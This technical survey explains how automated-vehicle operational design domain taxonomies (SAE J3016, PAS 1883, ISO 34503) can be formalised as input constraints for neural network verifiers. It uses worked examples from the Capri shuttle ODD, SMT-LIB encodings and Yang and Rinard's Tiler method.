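# Turning operational design domain taxonomies into formal constraints on neural network inputs

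## What an operational design domain is and what a verifier needs

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers design a driving automation system. These conditions include the type of road, the weather, the light and the other road users. Manufacturers write ODDs to state a vehicle's abilities and limits, and regulators, insurers and city councils read them to learn what those are.

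Formal verification of neural networks developed separately from work on ODDs. Its central tool is the verifier, a program that proves or refutes that a property of a network holds for every input in a defined set. Automated vehicles often use neural networks to interpret camera images, so an obvious goal is to prove a property across the whole ODD, for instance that the network detects a pedestrian in all the conditions the vehicle is meant to handle. A verifier can attempt such a proof only after someone has translated the ODD into a set of network inputs.

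### The definition and the attribute trees

The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics. One of J3016's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

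J3016 also defines the six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). ODDs matter most at Levels 3 and 4, where the system performs the entire driving task but only under certain conditions. At Level 3 a person must take over when the system requests it, and at Level 4 the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system has no ODD limits.

J3016 does not list the attributes that an ODD has to specify, such as rainfall or lane width. Two other documents do. The older is *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (PAS 1883:2020), from the British Standards Institution (BSI). It arranges the attributes in a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers everything that does not move, such as drivable areas, junctions and buildings. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, illumination and radio connectivity.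 Dynamic elements cover traffic and the automated vehicle itself.

The international successor, ISO 34503:2023 (*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*), keeps the three branches and adds requirements for writing an ODD, such as a clause on objective boundaries and rules for statements that include, exclude or attach a condition to an attribute.

BSI withdrew PAS 1883:2020 on 25 March 2025. Its content had already informed ISO 34503, so BSI (2025) reissued PAS 1883 as guidance on applying the ISO standard, adding examples and removing the material that ISO 34503 had superseded. The first edition of ISO 34503, published in 2023, was still current in August 2026.

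J3016 dates from January 2014, and its latest edition as of March 2026 is the revision SAE International published in April 2021. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), numbered PAS 22736, is technically equivalent, and ISO 34503 takes its terms from that document. ISO/SAE began work on a successor to PAS 22736 in August 2023. Outside the standards bodies, *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) argues for revising J3016, drawing on a workshop with seven experts and a review of manuals and media coverage. Its criticisms mainly concern the six automation levels and how drivers misread them, so the ODD definition looks fairly stable.

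### One published ODD

Annex A of PAS 1883:2020 contains the ODD for a trial in which the Capri project ran an automated shuttle off-road in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, London. The ODD's text version is short enough to give almost in full.

| Attribute | What the Capri ODD allows |
|---|---|
| Drivable area type | Shared space |
| Geometry | Straight lines and curves; up-slopes, down-slopes and level ground |
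| Surface conditions | Mirage, snow, standing water, wet road |
| Surface features | Cracks, swells |
| Surface type | Segmented (such as slabs or cobbles), uniform (such as asphalt) |
| Wind | Up to 15 m/s |
| Rainfall | Up to 10 mm/h |
| Snowfall | Light, moderate |
| Illumination | Day, night, cloudiness, artificial illumination |
| Agent types | Vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorised agents |

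A companion checklist adds exclusions (no ice, no flooding, no potholes, no ruts) and limits snow and standing water to small depths.

The table is already close to a formal definition in logic. Each row is a condition that holds or fails at a given place and time, and the vehicle is inside its ODD when all the rows hold. ISO intends engineers to use the ODD in much the same way, to judge whether a test scenario lies inside it, outside it or at its boundary.

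Attributes can depend on each other. BSI gives the example of a system with a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. This ODD is a union of two blocks, one for dry weather and one for rain, so a table with a single range for speed cannot express it.

Under BSI's rules, a stakeholder who names an attribute at a high level must comply with everything beneath it in the tree, including attributes they don't mention. The Capri entry "day" therefore covers every height and direction of the sun, so anyone who formalises it has to include difficult cases such as a low sun straight ahead.

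An ODD's boundary is less strict in practice than in its written definition. Under J3016, a temporary change, such as a short stretch of hidden lane lines, need not count as leaving the ODD if the system can cope by other means for a while. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything in the environment where the vehicle is deployed.

### What a verifier takes as input

A verifier treats a neural network as a function that maps one list of numbers to another. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, and a colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels is a list of about 6.2 million values. The output might be one score per class of object.

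Proving such a network correct outright is not feasible. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) explains why with the example of recognising cats. Nobody can define correct cat recognition mathematically, which is why a trained network is used for it. People can, however, state narrower properties that a good network ought to have.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the standard form of such a property:

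for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

Here f is the network and x is any possible input. The precondition P specifies which inputs the claim covers, and the postcondition Q specifies which outputs are acceptable. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or proves that none exists. The formula places no constraint on outputs for inputs outside P. An ODD similarly specifies the conditions under which a manufacturer vouches for the system, so it seems usable as P without modification.

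The fit is that good in one well-known case. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding a collision. It receives five measurements, including the distance, angles and relative speeds of the two aircraft, and picks one of five advisories. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Cordeiro and colleagues describe how this translates into a precondition, given as an interval for each of the five inputs, and a constraint on the output. The precondition follows the verbal description almost word for word because the inputs are physical quantities.

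Most verifiers accept only simple shapes as P. The most common is a box, which sets a lower and upper limit for each input number. A polytope, the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, is more general. It can also relate pixels to each other, for example by requiring that two neighbours differ by at most 0.1. The usual query language, VNN-LIB, cannot treat an image as a single object, so limits must be written separately for each number. Cordeiro and colleagues report that a property of a small image classifier that could be stated in one line takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

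For images, P is usually a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of one reference input. The matching property is robustness, which requires that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, or leave the predicted class unchanged. If distance is measured as the largest change to any single pixel, the norm ball is a box.

A toy case shows the mechanics. Take an image of three pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first two show dry paving and the third shows a pedestrian's pale coat:

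x̂ = (0.50, 0.52, 0.90).

The "network" computes the third value minus the average of the first two and reports a pedestrian when this score exceeds 0.2. The reference image scores 0.90 − 0.51 = 0.39. When ε is 0.02, about five grey levels out of 255, the worst image in the ball has the paving as bright and the coat as dark as the limits allow. That image is (0.52, 0.54, 0.88), and it scores 0.35. No image in the ball scores lower, so this one calculation shows that the network reports a pedestrian in all of the infinitely many images there. When ε is 0.1, the worst image is (0.60, 0.62, 0.80). It scores 0.19, which is below the threshold, so the property is false and this image is a counterexample.

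The set of interest often has an awkward shape, so engineers replace it with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains it. Suppose that in the toy case distance meant straight-line distance. The ball of radius 0.1 would then be round, and the box with ε = 0.1 would enclose it. A proof for the box would also hold for the round ball, because the box contains every point of the ball. A counterexample in the box, however, may lie outside the ball. The counterexample (0.60, 0.62, 0.80) is in a corner of the box, about 0.17 from the reference image, and the lowest score inside the round ball is about 0.27, so the property holds throughout the ball. Over-approximation never yields a false proof, but it can yield false alarms, and a looser enclosing set will yield more of them. Many verifiers also over-approximate internally when they push a whole set of inputs through the network layer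 by layer.

### A limit on rain is not a limit on pixels

The ODD entry "rainfall up to 10 mm/h" describes rain in a London park, while P constrains brightness values. If the shuttle's network took a rain gauge reading r as one of its inputs, the entry could be used directly as a precondition, 0 ≤ r ≤ 10, as in ACAS Xu. But the network takes a camera image, which has no coordinate for rain.

A norm ball around a photograph of the dry path can fail to cover moderate bad weather. In the toy case, suppose that rain darkens the paving and slightly dulls the coat, so that the camera records (0.30, 0.32, 0.85). (The numbers are invented, but wet paving does generally look darker.) The largest change is 0.20, so this image lies far outside both balls tried above, and a proof for either would not apply to it.

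The ball could be enlarged to ε = 0.2, but it would then also contain (0.70, 0.72, 0.70), in which the paving is brighter and the coat blends into it. That image scores −0.01, so the verifier correctly reports a failure, but the image has no connection with rain. The rainy image scores 0.54, higher than the dry one, so rain made this pedestrian easier to detect.

No value of ε corresponds to rain at 10 mm/h. The radius ε measures a difference in brightness, and rain changes some pixels a lot and others hardly at all, in patterns that depend on the scene. A norm ball treats every pattern of change within its radius alike, so it is a reasonable description of the small disturbances to a single image that robustness is about, but a poor description of weather.

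Adding more photographs helps only partly. The inputs a network will meet in operation are a small fraction of all possible lists of pixel values, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that fraction. The common workaround is to approximate it with a union of small balls, one around each training image. Photographs taken in the park in light and moderate rain would place some of the balls inside the Capri ODD. But the proof would still cover only those photographs and images very close to them, and an image of a pedestrian in a different coat, a few metres further on, may well fall outside every ball.

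A mapping from the world to the network's inputs is still missing. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as an embedding function, which turns objects of the original problem into input vectors, and call the separation between specifications on either side of it the "embedding gap". In ACAS Xu, that function does little more than pass on measurements. For a camera, it involves the light, the air, the lens, the sensor and every surface in view, including many that no ODD mentions. A precondition that captured the meaning of the Capri entry would have to admit every image in the feasible input set, that is, every image that some scene inside the ODD could produce. It could also admit others, at the risk of false alarms. Writing it requires a rule over pixel values that never rejects an image the shuttle's camera could have recorded in rain of 10 mm/h or less.

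## How the standards define and measure each attribute

A constraint on pixels for the Capri shuttle can be no more exact than the ODD it is based on. Some of that ODD's entries, such as rain of up to 10 mm/h, look precise enough for a program to check. Others, such as the one permitting animals, name a category but set no limit on it. The standards define each attribute separately, and the definitions vary considerably in how much they specify.

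### Scenery

BSI divides scenery into zones, drivable areas, junctions, special structures (such as bridges and tunnels), fixed road structures and temporary road structures. Most entries are lists of options. A junction, for example, is either a roundabout or an intersection. Roundabouts come in five types, each with or without signals, and intersections in another five, so the taxonomy distinguishes 15 kinds of junction. A surface is loose, segmented or uniform, and damage to it is classed as cracks, potholes, ruts or swells.

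A few scenery attributes are numeric, including lane width and curve radius. Slope could be too, but BSI classifies it only as up, down or level. The Capri ODD allows up-slopes and sets no maximum gradient, so as written it allows any uphill gradient.

The fixed road structures are buildings, street lights, street furniture and vegetation. BSI gives bollards as an example of street furniture but does not subdivide any of the four categories. An engineer can check whether a path has vegetation beside it, but the word covers both a mown verge and a willow that hides half the path.

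ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, has longer lists. It adds primary roads to the road types, and ports, freight distribution centres and mobile work zones to the zones. Because the names of road types differ between countries, anyone who uses one must also define it. Lane markings can be clear, blurred, temporary or absent, whereas BSI lists only "lane marking". Blurring matters for a camera, but the definition sets no level of wear at which a marking counts as blurred. Instead, ISO requires whoever writes the ODD to provide an objective measurement for every attribute. For lane markings, this might be the contrast between paint and asphalt, with a threshold that the writer has to choose.

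ISO also specifies that an ODD naming a zone includes everything inside the zone unless the ODD explicitly excludes it. Naming the Olympic Park as a geofenced zone would therefore replace "vegetation" in general with the plants that grow there. Someone could survey these plants, although the survey would soon go out of date.

### Environmental conditions

This branch contains most of the physical units. BSI specifies wind speed in metres per second, as an average over a stated interval (it recommends 2 to 10 minutes) and a gust value, which is the peak of a 3-second rolling mean. Rainfall is in millimetres per hour, and the ODD must include the time interval and spatial scale of the figure.

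BSI grades snowfall by visibility, as judged by an observer. Snow is light if visibility exceeds 1 km, moderate between 0.5 and 1 km, and heavy below 0.5 km. BSI explains that snowfall rates are hard to measure directly and that the build-up of snow on surfaces may matter more. The grades apply only where snow alone is affecting visibility, so they do not cover snow and fog together.

The taxonomy measures fog, dust, smoke and other airborne particles by meteorological optical range (MOR). This is the distance, in metres, that a parallel beam from an incandescent lamp with a colour temperature of 2700 K travels through the atmosphere before its luminous flux falls to 5% of its original value. MOR is a property of the air that an instrument can measure, and it is directly linked to what a camera records.

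Illumination attributes use a mix of numbers, categories and examples. Daytime means an ambient illuminance above 2000 lux, and night means less than 1 lux. The sun's elevation is a range in degrees, but its direction is only given as in front, behind, left or right. Cloud cover is measured in oktas, or eighths of the sky. Artificial illumination has no unit, and BSI only gives streetlights and the lights of oncoming vehicles as examples.

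The last environmental attribute is connectivity, which covers radio links and satellite positioning, neither of which is visible in a camera image. ISO has a separate clause for air temperature, while BSI mentions it only in a note on optional extras, along with humidity and hail.

### Dynamic elements

For traffic, BSI lists agent density, traffic volume, flow rate, agent type and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. Density, volume and flow rate are quantities, but the text gives no unit or averaging interval for any of them. BSI also lists the automated vehicle's own speed as a required attribute.

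Agent types must include animals and vulnerable road users. A vulnerable road user is anyone more vulnerable to injury than a typical occupant of a car, lorry, bus or coach, and BSI's examples include horse riders, people on mobility scooters and motorcyclists. The Capri ODD allows "vulnerable road users" and, separately, "non-motorised agents". Because the first category includes motorcyclists, the ODD read literally allows motorcycles on a shared path in a park, which the project probably did not intend.

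### The attributes sorted by type of measurement

The taxonomy groups attributes by subject, so attributes that need quite different treatment appear together. For formalisation, it is more useful to group them by how someone would establish their values, as the table does for the main attributes in PAS 1883:2020.

| How the value is established | Attributes | What it becomes in logic |
|---|---|---|
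| A number with a unit | Lane width, curve radius, vehicle speed, MOR (m), illuminance (lux), sun elevation (degrees) | An interval |
| An average over time or area | Wind speed (m/s), rainfall (mm/h), traffic density, volume and flow | An interval, plus a stated averaging window |
| A choice from a closed list | Road type, junction type, lane type, surface type, surface damage, direction of the sun | Membership of a finite set, or a yes/no value for each option |
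| Membership of an open class | Vegetation, buildings, street furniture, animals, vulnerable road users, surface contamination | A yes/no value that leaves the appearance of the members open |
| A human judgement | Snowfall, cloudiness in words (clear, partly cloudy, overcast) | A label whose boundary depends on the observer |

Some attributes can move from one row to another. Cloudiness becomes numeric once the writer of an ODD uses oktas, and visibility in snow would become numeric if an instrument measured it instead of an observer. An open class is harder to move. If BSI split "animals" into dogs, geese and foxes, each would still be an open class.

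### Where the wording is not exact enough

Even attributes with units can be ambiguous. The Capri ODD allows rain "up to 10 mm/h" but does not give the interval or spatial scale that BSI requires. If 10 mm of rain falls in ten minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the average over the hour is 10 mm/h, which is within the limit. The average over the ten minutes is 60 mm/h, which BSI would class as violent rain. Whether the shuttle left its ODD therefore depends on the averaging interval.

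A short interval would not remove the problem entirely, since rain can vary over tens of metres and the gauge may be some way from the vehicle. BSI warns that rainfall at the vehicle's exact position may be much higher than the stated value. It also notes that the effect on the system may depend on drop size, which a figure in mm/h does not measure.

The Capri wind limit of 15 m/s has a similar gap. When the wind averages 12 m/s with gusts of 18 m/s, the shuttle is inside its ODD if the limit refers to the average and outside if it refers to gusts.

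Some of the suggested bands overlap. Cloud cover of 0 to 1 okta is "clear" and 1 to 2 oktas is "partly cloudy", so 1 okta is both. Rainfall of exactly 7.6 mm/h is likewise both moderate and heavy. The written definition of "clear" also excludes any possibility of cloud obscuring the sun, but a cloud covering 1 okta, an eighth of the sky, can easily do so. BSI lets stakeholders choose other bands, so these faults are easy to fix, as long as everyone working on a vehicle makes the same changes.

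Gaps between bands can cause worse problems. The taxonomy combines "night or low-ambient lighting condition" in one entry, and low-ambient light is anything between the thresholds for day and night. The Capri ODD allows "day" and "night" but does not mention low-ambient light. The project presumably meant to allow dusk as well, but if a programmer applies the numerical definitions, the shuttle leaves its ODD every evening when the light falls below 2000 lux and re-enters it when the light falls below 1 lux.

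The lists sometimes omit ordinary conditions. Neither BSI's surface conditions nor the Capri ODD has an entry for a dry road, so a program that treats the Capri entries as a complete list of permitted values would reject a dry path. The entries work better as separate yes/no values, with ice and flooding fixed at "no" and the others free to vary. The permission for light and moderate snowfall also needs a value for no snow, or the shuttle could run only while it was snowing.

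The two Capri versions also define different sets. The checklist limits the depth of snow and standing water but gives no figure, and the text version omits this limit. Neither version states the shuttle's speed.

Another example in the same annex, for a vehicle that runs on larger roads, allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which literally means a radius of less than 2 mm. The drafters must have meant curvature, the reciprocal of the radius, so the rule should allow curves with a radius above 500 m. Someone who noticed only that 1/500 m was far too small might correct the rule to "radius below 500 m", which would allow tight bends and exclude gentle ones.

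### Rules that link attributes

Fixing each attribute separately is still not enough, because some limits depend on others, as in BSI's example of a lower top speed in rain. A checklist with one cell for speed would be either too permissive in rain or too strict on a dry road. With r for rainfall and v for speed in mph, the correct rule is a pair of implications:

(r = 0 → v ≤ 70) and (r > 0 → v ≤ 40).

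BSI acknowledges that tables can miss dependencies between attributes, and its annex contains an example. The checklist for the vehicle on larger roads has "yes" for motorways, but the text version of the same ODD forbids motorways in rainfall. A motorway in drizzle is therefore inside the ODD according to the checklist but outside it according to the text.

ISO prescribes a format for such relationships and repeats the speed example with the same figures, but in km/h. It also permits limits that involve time, such as "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall". Unlike a relationship between two attributes, such a limit requires more than a description of current conditions to determine whether the vehicle is inside its ODD. The description would need an extra entry, such as how many minutes the heavy rain has already lasted.

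### Formal languages for ODDs

Several groups have tried to replace prose and checklists with notations that a computer can process. The most mathematical version comes from Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. Each attribute has a set of possible values, D₁ for the first attribute, D₂ for the next, and so on. The operational domain is the set of all combinations:

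OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ.

A specification consists of statements such as "road type = motorway", combined using "and" and "not". The ODD is the subset of the operational domain for which the specification is true. An ODD belongs to a particular vehicle and changes when that vehicle's sensors change, so on this account the standards' "ODD taxonomies" are taxonomies of the operational domain.

Shakeri illustrates the definitions with a system that may operate on motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. The formal version of the speed limit is "speed < 60 km/h", which excludes 60 km/h even though the original description allows it. Shakeri leaves conditional statements for future work, but the grammar can already express the rule for speed in rain as "not (r > 0 and v > 40)". A time limit would need the extra entry for elapsed minutes.

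Software tools can also catch values outside an allowed range. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) encoded ISO 34503 in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. Their template gives each attribute a type. Lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2, the direction of travel must be left-hand or right-hand, and the speed limit may not exceed 30. When they entered a speed limit of 31, Pkl rejected the file and reported the violated constraint. A similar range for curve radius would have caught the radius of 2 mm.

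The numbers in the template have no units, however, so BSI's 70 and 40 mph would be indistinguishable from ISO's 70 and 40 km/h. Skoglund and colleagues see the main difficulty as keeping the encoded parameters aligned with the meaning of the taxonomy, rather than the syntax.

ASAM (2025), an association that standardises tools for vehicle development and testing, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a common exchange format, on 3 April 2025. OpenODD defines a data model for taxonomies and for rules that include or exclude conditions. Engineers can write them in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in spreadsheets or in a language for test scenarios. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Andreas Richter of Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles described an implementation at the group's affiliate MOIA America at an ASAM seminar in 2026.

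An earlier concept paper from ASAM requires every ODD to draw a binary boundary across all the attributes of its taxonomy, but also states that no taxonomy can be exhaustive. Readers therefore need a rule for attributes that an ODD leaves out. Under a permissive reading, which Shakeri adopts as a basic assumption, the ODD allows every value of a missing attribute. Under a restrictive reading, which Skoglund and colleagues use, it allows only what it lists. The Capri ODD, for example, does not mention fog, so the restrictive reading excludes even a light mist. The permissive reading includes fog so dense that the camera could hardly see a pedestrian, which would make it hopeless to try to prove detection across the whole ODD.

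### The Capri weather rules as a formula

Once someone has made these choices, the translation into logic is routine. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, automated it with a tool that converts ODDs from YAML into SMT-LIB, the input language of a family of programs called SMT solvers. Such a solver determines whether any assignment of values makes a formula true. Written in SMT-LIB, the Capri limits on wind, rain and snow look like this:

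```
(declare-const wind Real)   ; m/s, 10-minute mean
(declare-const rain Real)   ; mm/h, 1-minute mean
(declare-const snowfall String)
(define-fun capri_weather () Bool
  (and (<= 0.0 wind 15.0)
       (<= 0.0 rain 10.0)
       (or (= snowfall "none")
           (= snowfall "light")
           (= snowfall "moderate"))))
```

The averaging intervals and the value "none" do not come from the Capri document and were added here. The solver ignores everything after a semicolon, so the intervals do not affect its answer and matter only to whoever supplies the measurements.

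Rafie and colleagues use the solver Z3 to check whether an ODD is consistent, meaning that at least one combination of values satisfies it, and whether a particular situation satisfies it. In their example, a parking assistant accepts a space longer than 12 m on a curve, unless the surface has puddles or snow and the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. Z3 correctly found that a 13 m space on the snowy shoulder of a curve violated this ODD. The tool also handled an ODD with 1,000 variables, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

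A consistency check can miss mistakes in what a rule means. It would accept the rule "radius below 1/500 m", because a radius of 1 mm satisfies it, unless the solver was also given a minimum radius for real roads. The answer for a particular situation also can't be more reliable than the measured values, and Shakeri notes that the techniques for measuring them remain largely unstandardised.

The formula capri_weather is a predicate, a condition that is true or false of each world state. A world state is a full description of the scene and the sensor at one moment, including the many details that no taxonomy lists. The predicate depends only on wind, rain and snowfall. The solver might return wind 0, rain 0 and snowfall "none" as an example that satisfies it. These values fit both an empty path at noon and a crowded one at midnight, and they do not determine the brightness of any pixel. Adding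 the other Capri rows would narrow the conditions in the park, but the formula would still contain no variable for anything in the image.

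## From world states to the set of possible images

A function from world states to images would connect the Capri formula to a verifier's precondition. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, included such a function in the specification. They describe the result as the first systematic way to specify that a perception network is correct on every input it is meant for. Earlier work mostly dealt with robustness around chosen examples.

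### The specification

The state space S contains every world state in which the network should work. For an automated vehicle, these are the states that satisfy the ODD. The observation process g maps each state s to g(s), the set of inputs that the sensor could produce in that state. g(s) is a set because noise can make two photographs of the same scene differ. The ground truth λ maps each state to the correct answer, such as the vehicle's distance from the centreline.

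S and g together determine the feasible input set, which Yang and Rinard call the target input space:

X̃ = {x : some s in S has x ∈ g(s)}.

The network f is correct to within a tolerance Δ if |f(x) − λ(s)| ≤ Δ for every s in S and every x in g(s). S and g define the images in X̃ implicitly, so nobody has to write them down.

The three-pixel image from earlier gives a small example. Let w be the wetness of the path, from 0 (dry) to 1 (soaked), and let

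g(w) = (0.50 − 0.20w, 0.52 − 0.20w, 0.90 − 0.05w).

This function gives the dry image at w = 0 and the rainy one at w = 1. The feasible input set is the line segment between them. All three pixels vary, but they depend only on w, so most combinations of pixel values near the segment cannot occur.

### How Tiler works

Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, splits the infinite set of states into a finite number of pieces and handles each one separately. It has five steps.

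1. Divide S into tiles S₁, S₂, and so on, which must cover all of S. The images that the states in tile Sᵢ can produce form a set Xᵢ, and these sets together cover X̃.
2. Bound the truth. For each tile, find numbers lᵢ and uᵢ such that the correct answer lies between them for every state in the tile.
3. Box the images. For each pixel, find a lower and an upper limit that hold for every image in Xᵢ. These limits define a box Bᵢ, which must contain all of Xᵢ.
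4. Bound the output. A verifier finds numbers l′ᵢ and u′ᵢ such that the network's output lies between them for every image in Bᵢ.
5. Compare. The error bound for the tile is eᵢ = max(u′ᵢ − lᵢ, uᵢ − l′ᵢ), and the largest eᵢ is the bound for the whole of S.

For instance, if the true offset in a tile lies between 10.0 and 10.1 and the output lies between 9.6 and 10.8, the error can't exceed 0.8.

To prove that this is sound, let s be any state in S and x any image that it can produce. Then s lies in some tile Sᵢ, so the correct answer is between lᵢ and uᵢ. The image x lies in Xᵢ and therefore in Bᵢ, so the network's output is between l′ᵢ and u′ᵢ. This means the output differs from the correct answer by at most eᵢ.

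The argument fails if any of the conditions fails. Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose an engineer rendered images from a few camera positions in each tile and took the lowest and highest value of each pixel. A thin white line might cross a pixel only between two of those positions. The box would then be too narrow, and the proof could be false. The engineer therefore needs to know enough about the mathematics of g to bound it over a whole tile, not just be able to run it.

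For classification, each tile should contain only one correct class. The verifier then checks that this class has the highest score throughout the box.

### The road scene

Yang and Rinard's main test uses an idealised straight road with a centreline and two side lines, under a black sky. The camera's height is fixed, but its offset from the centreline varies from −40 to 40 units and its viewing angle from −60 to 60 degrees. If a unit is about 5 cm, as they suggest, each lane is 2.5 m wide and the camera is 1 m above the road. The observation process sends a ray through each of 32 by 32 pixels and records the brightness of the point it hits. A small convolutional network estimates the offset and angle from the resulting greyscale image.

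Steps of 0.1 in both parameters give 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles. As the camera moves within a tile, the point shown by a pixel moves across a patch of the scene, and the darkest and brightest values in that patch become the pixel's limits. The limits for all the pixels form a box, and for each box a solver computed the minimum and maximum of both network outputs. These 3.84 million optimisation problems took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

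| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the parameter | 80 units | 120° |
| Proven error bound, all tiles | 12.66 units | 7.13° |
| Proven error bound, best 99% of the state space | 2.65 units | 3.69° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units | 4.08° |

At 5 cm per unit, the network's offset error is never more than 63 cm. That is a quarter of a lane, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful for steering. Sampling found real errors of up to 46 cm, so most of the 63 cm comes from the network rather than from looseness in the proof. Across 99% of the state space, the guaranteed limit is only about 13 cm.

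The rest of the difference between the proven and sampled errors has two causes. One is that the correct answer varies within a tile, so even a perfect network would get an error bound equal to the tile's width. The other is that each box contains images that no camera position in the tile can produce. In the toy case, the box around the whole line includes an image of dry paving with the duller, rain-soaked coat, which scores 0.34, while the lowest score on the line is 0.39. Splitting the wetness range in half raises the lowest score across the two boxes to 0.365.

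Smaller tiles tighten the bounds but take longer to check. Yang and Rinard therefore tried an adaptive method that starts with tiles of 0.2 and splits only those that miss a target accuracy or exceed the solver's time limit. With the 99% figures in the table as targets, this method verified 99.7% of the state space in about 9 hours, while uniform tiles of 0.05 took 45.5 hours to reach the same percentage. The total time also rose for tiles larger than 0.2, because each optimisation problem became much harder.

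### Sensor noise and unfamiliar images

The road camera has no noise. In a second case study, Yang and Rinard added noise to a LiDAR sensor, which measures distance along 32 by 32 laser beams. A network uses the measurements to classify a sign as a square, triangle or circle.

The noise is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so no finite box contains every possible scan. Yang and Rinard extended the limits for each beam by five standard deviations. A whole scan then stays inside its box with a probability above 0.999, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. By these figures, up to about one scan in 1,700 could fall outside, or about one every three minutes at ten scans a second. The network may still classify such a scan correctly, but the proof doesn't cover it.

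Verification covered 96.9% of the state space with 5,400 tiles per shape and 98.6% with 21,600. It proved that the network always recognises a triangle. In some failed tiles, the counterexample looked nothing like the true shape, so it was a false alarm caused by a loose box. In others, it resembled the true shape, which suggests a real weakness in the network.

The stored boxes can also help detect illegal images while the network is running. Nobody has an explicit description of X̃, so it is hard to check directly whether a new image belongs to it. Yang and Rinard instead check whether the image lies in one of the boxes, which is easy, and flag it as illegal if it doesn't. They tested this on 500 ordinary images, 500 with random changes to every pixel, and 500 of a wider road with a double centreline. The detector accepted all the ordinary images and flagged all the others. Searching every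 box took about a second per image. Searching only near the network's estimate, which the proven error bound justifies, took 0.04 seconds.

The detector rejected every image with random pixel changes, which is less reassuring because real cameras also produce noise. An engineer would have to include that noise in g, as in the LiDAR case, and accept larger boxes.

### The scale reached by 2026

Later work still divides a state space into cells and uses a function from states to images, but it often verifies the behaviour of a whole vehicle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera frame and another sets the brakes, 20 times a second for up to 238 steps. A trained image generator serves as g. The grid of 10,000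 cells covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s.

For greyscale frames, a 2025 method by Cai, Fan and Bak left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell, using 1,043 hours of GPU time. The car always stops in time from 6,536 cells, and they found a collision in each of the other 3,464. No controller could have prevented most of these collisions, because the benchmark's maximum braking of 7.93 m/s² is too weak to stop the car in time from nearly a third of the grid.

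For colour frames, they decided just over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. Nearly all of the rest had not yet been analysed. This version also varies the sun's height from 0 to 90 degrees. The grid doesn't divide this range into steps, so the proof for each cell has to hold for the whole range.

The benchmark's advances are a longer manoeuvre, the use of colour and the variation in light. Its frames are still 32 by 32 pixels, as in Yang and Rinard's road scene, and its grid still has two dimensions. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 2,000 times as many values as the benchmark's colour frames, and an ODD has many more than two parameters.

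### Variables that no ODD lists

An ODD constrains only part of a world state. Write s = (a, u), where a contains the attributes and u contains the unlisted variables. These are features that affect the image but appear in no taxonomy, such as the texture of a coat, the pattern of the paving or a smear on the lens. If D(a) is the condition that the ODD imposes, a proof for the whole ODD has to establish that

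for all a and u, if D(a) and u ∈ U, then f is correct on every image in g(a, u).

U is the set of values that the unlisted variables may take. The standards don't define it, so whoever writes the proof has to.

In the toy case, let c be the brightness of the dry coat, which was previously 0.90. The network's score is then c − 0.51 + 0.15w, which passes the threshold of 0.2 if the coat is brighter than 0.71 on a dry path or 0.56 on a soaked one. No row of the Capri ODD restricts the coat's appearance. The claim that the network detects pedestrians throughout the ODD is therefore false, but restricting U to coats brighter than 0.71 makes it true.

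A workable U lies somewhere between the two rules for missing entries. Since no ODD lists coats, the restrictive rule would exclude every pedestrian who wears one. The permissive rule would admit even a coat that matches the paving exactly, and then no network could pass. The engineer has to state U alongside the ODD, because a reader who sees only the ODD will assume that the proof covers more than it does.

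Yang and Rinard's road scene has a very small U. All eleven parameters other than the offset and angle are constants, including the width of the road, the brightness of the tarmac and the camera's focal length. The sky's brightness is always zero, so any photograph with a sky that isn't black lies outside all 960,000 boxes.

Letting these constants vary would be easy to write down, but it would make the boxes much less useful. If the tarmac could have any brightness from black to white, the limits for every pixel showing tarmac would also run from black to white. The box would then contain images in which neighbouring patches of the same road are black or white at random. The verifier would also have to check these impossible images, even if the network handled uniform changes in brightness correctly.

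### Images that several world states share

The observation process is not invertible in general, so an image doesn't determine the state that produced it. Suppose that every length in the road scene grows by half. The lanes widen from 2.5 m to 3.75 m, the camera's height above the road rises from 1 m to 1.5 m, and an offset of 1 m becomes 1.5 m. Each camera ray now hits the road 1.5 times as far away, at a point with the same brightness as the point it hit before. The two images are identical in every pixel, so the network must give the same output for both.

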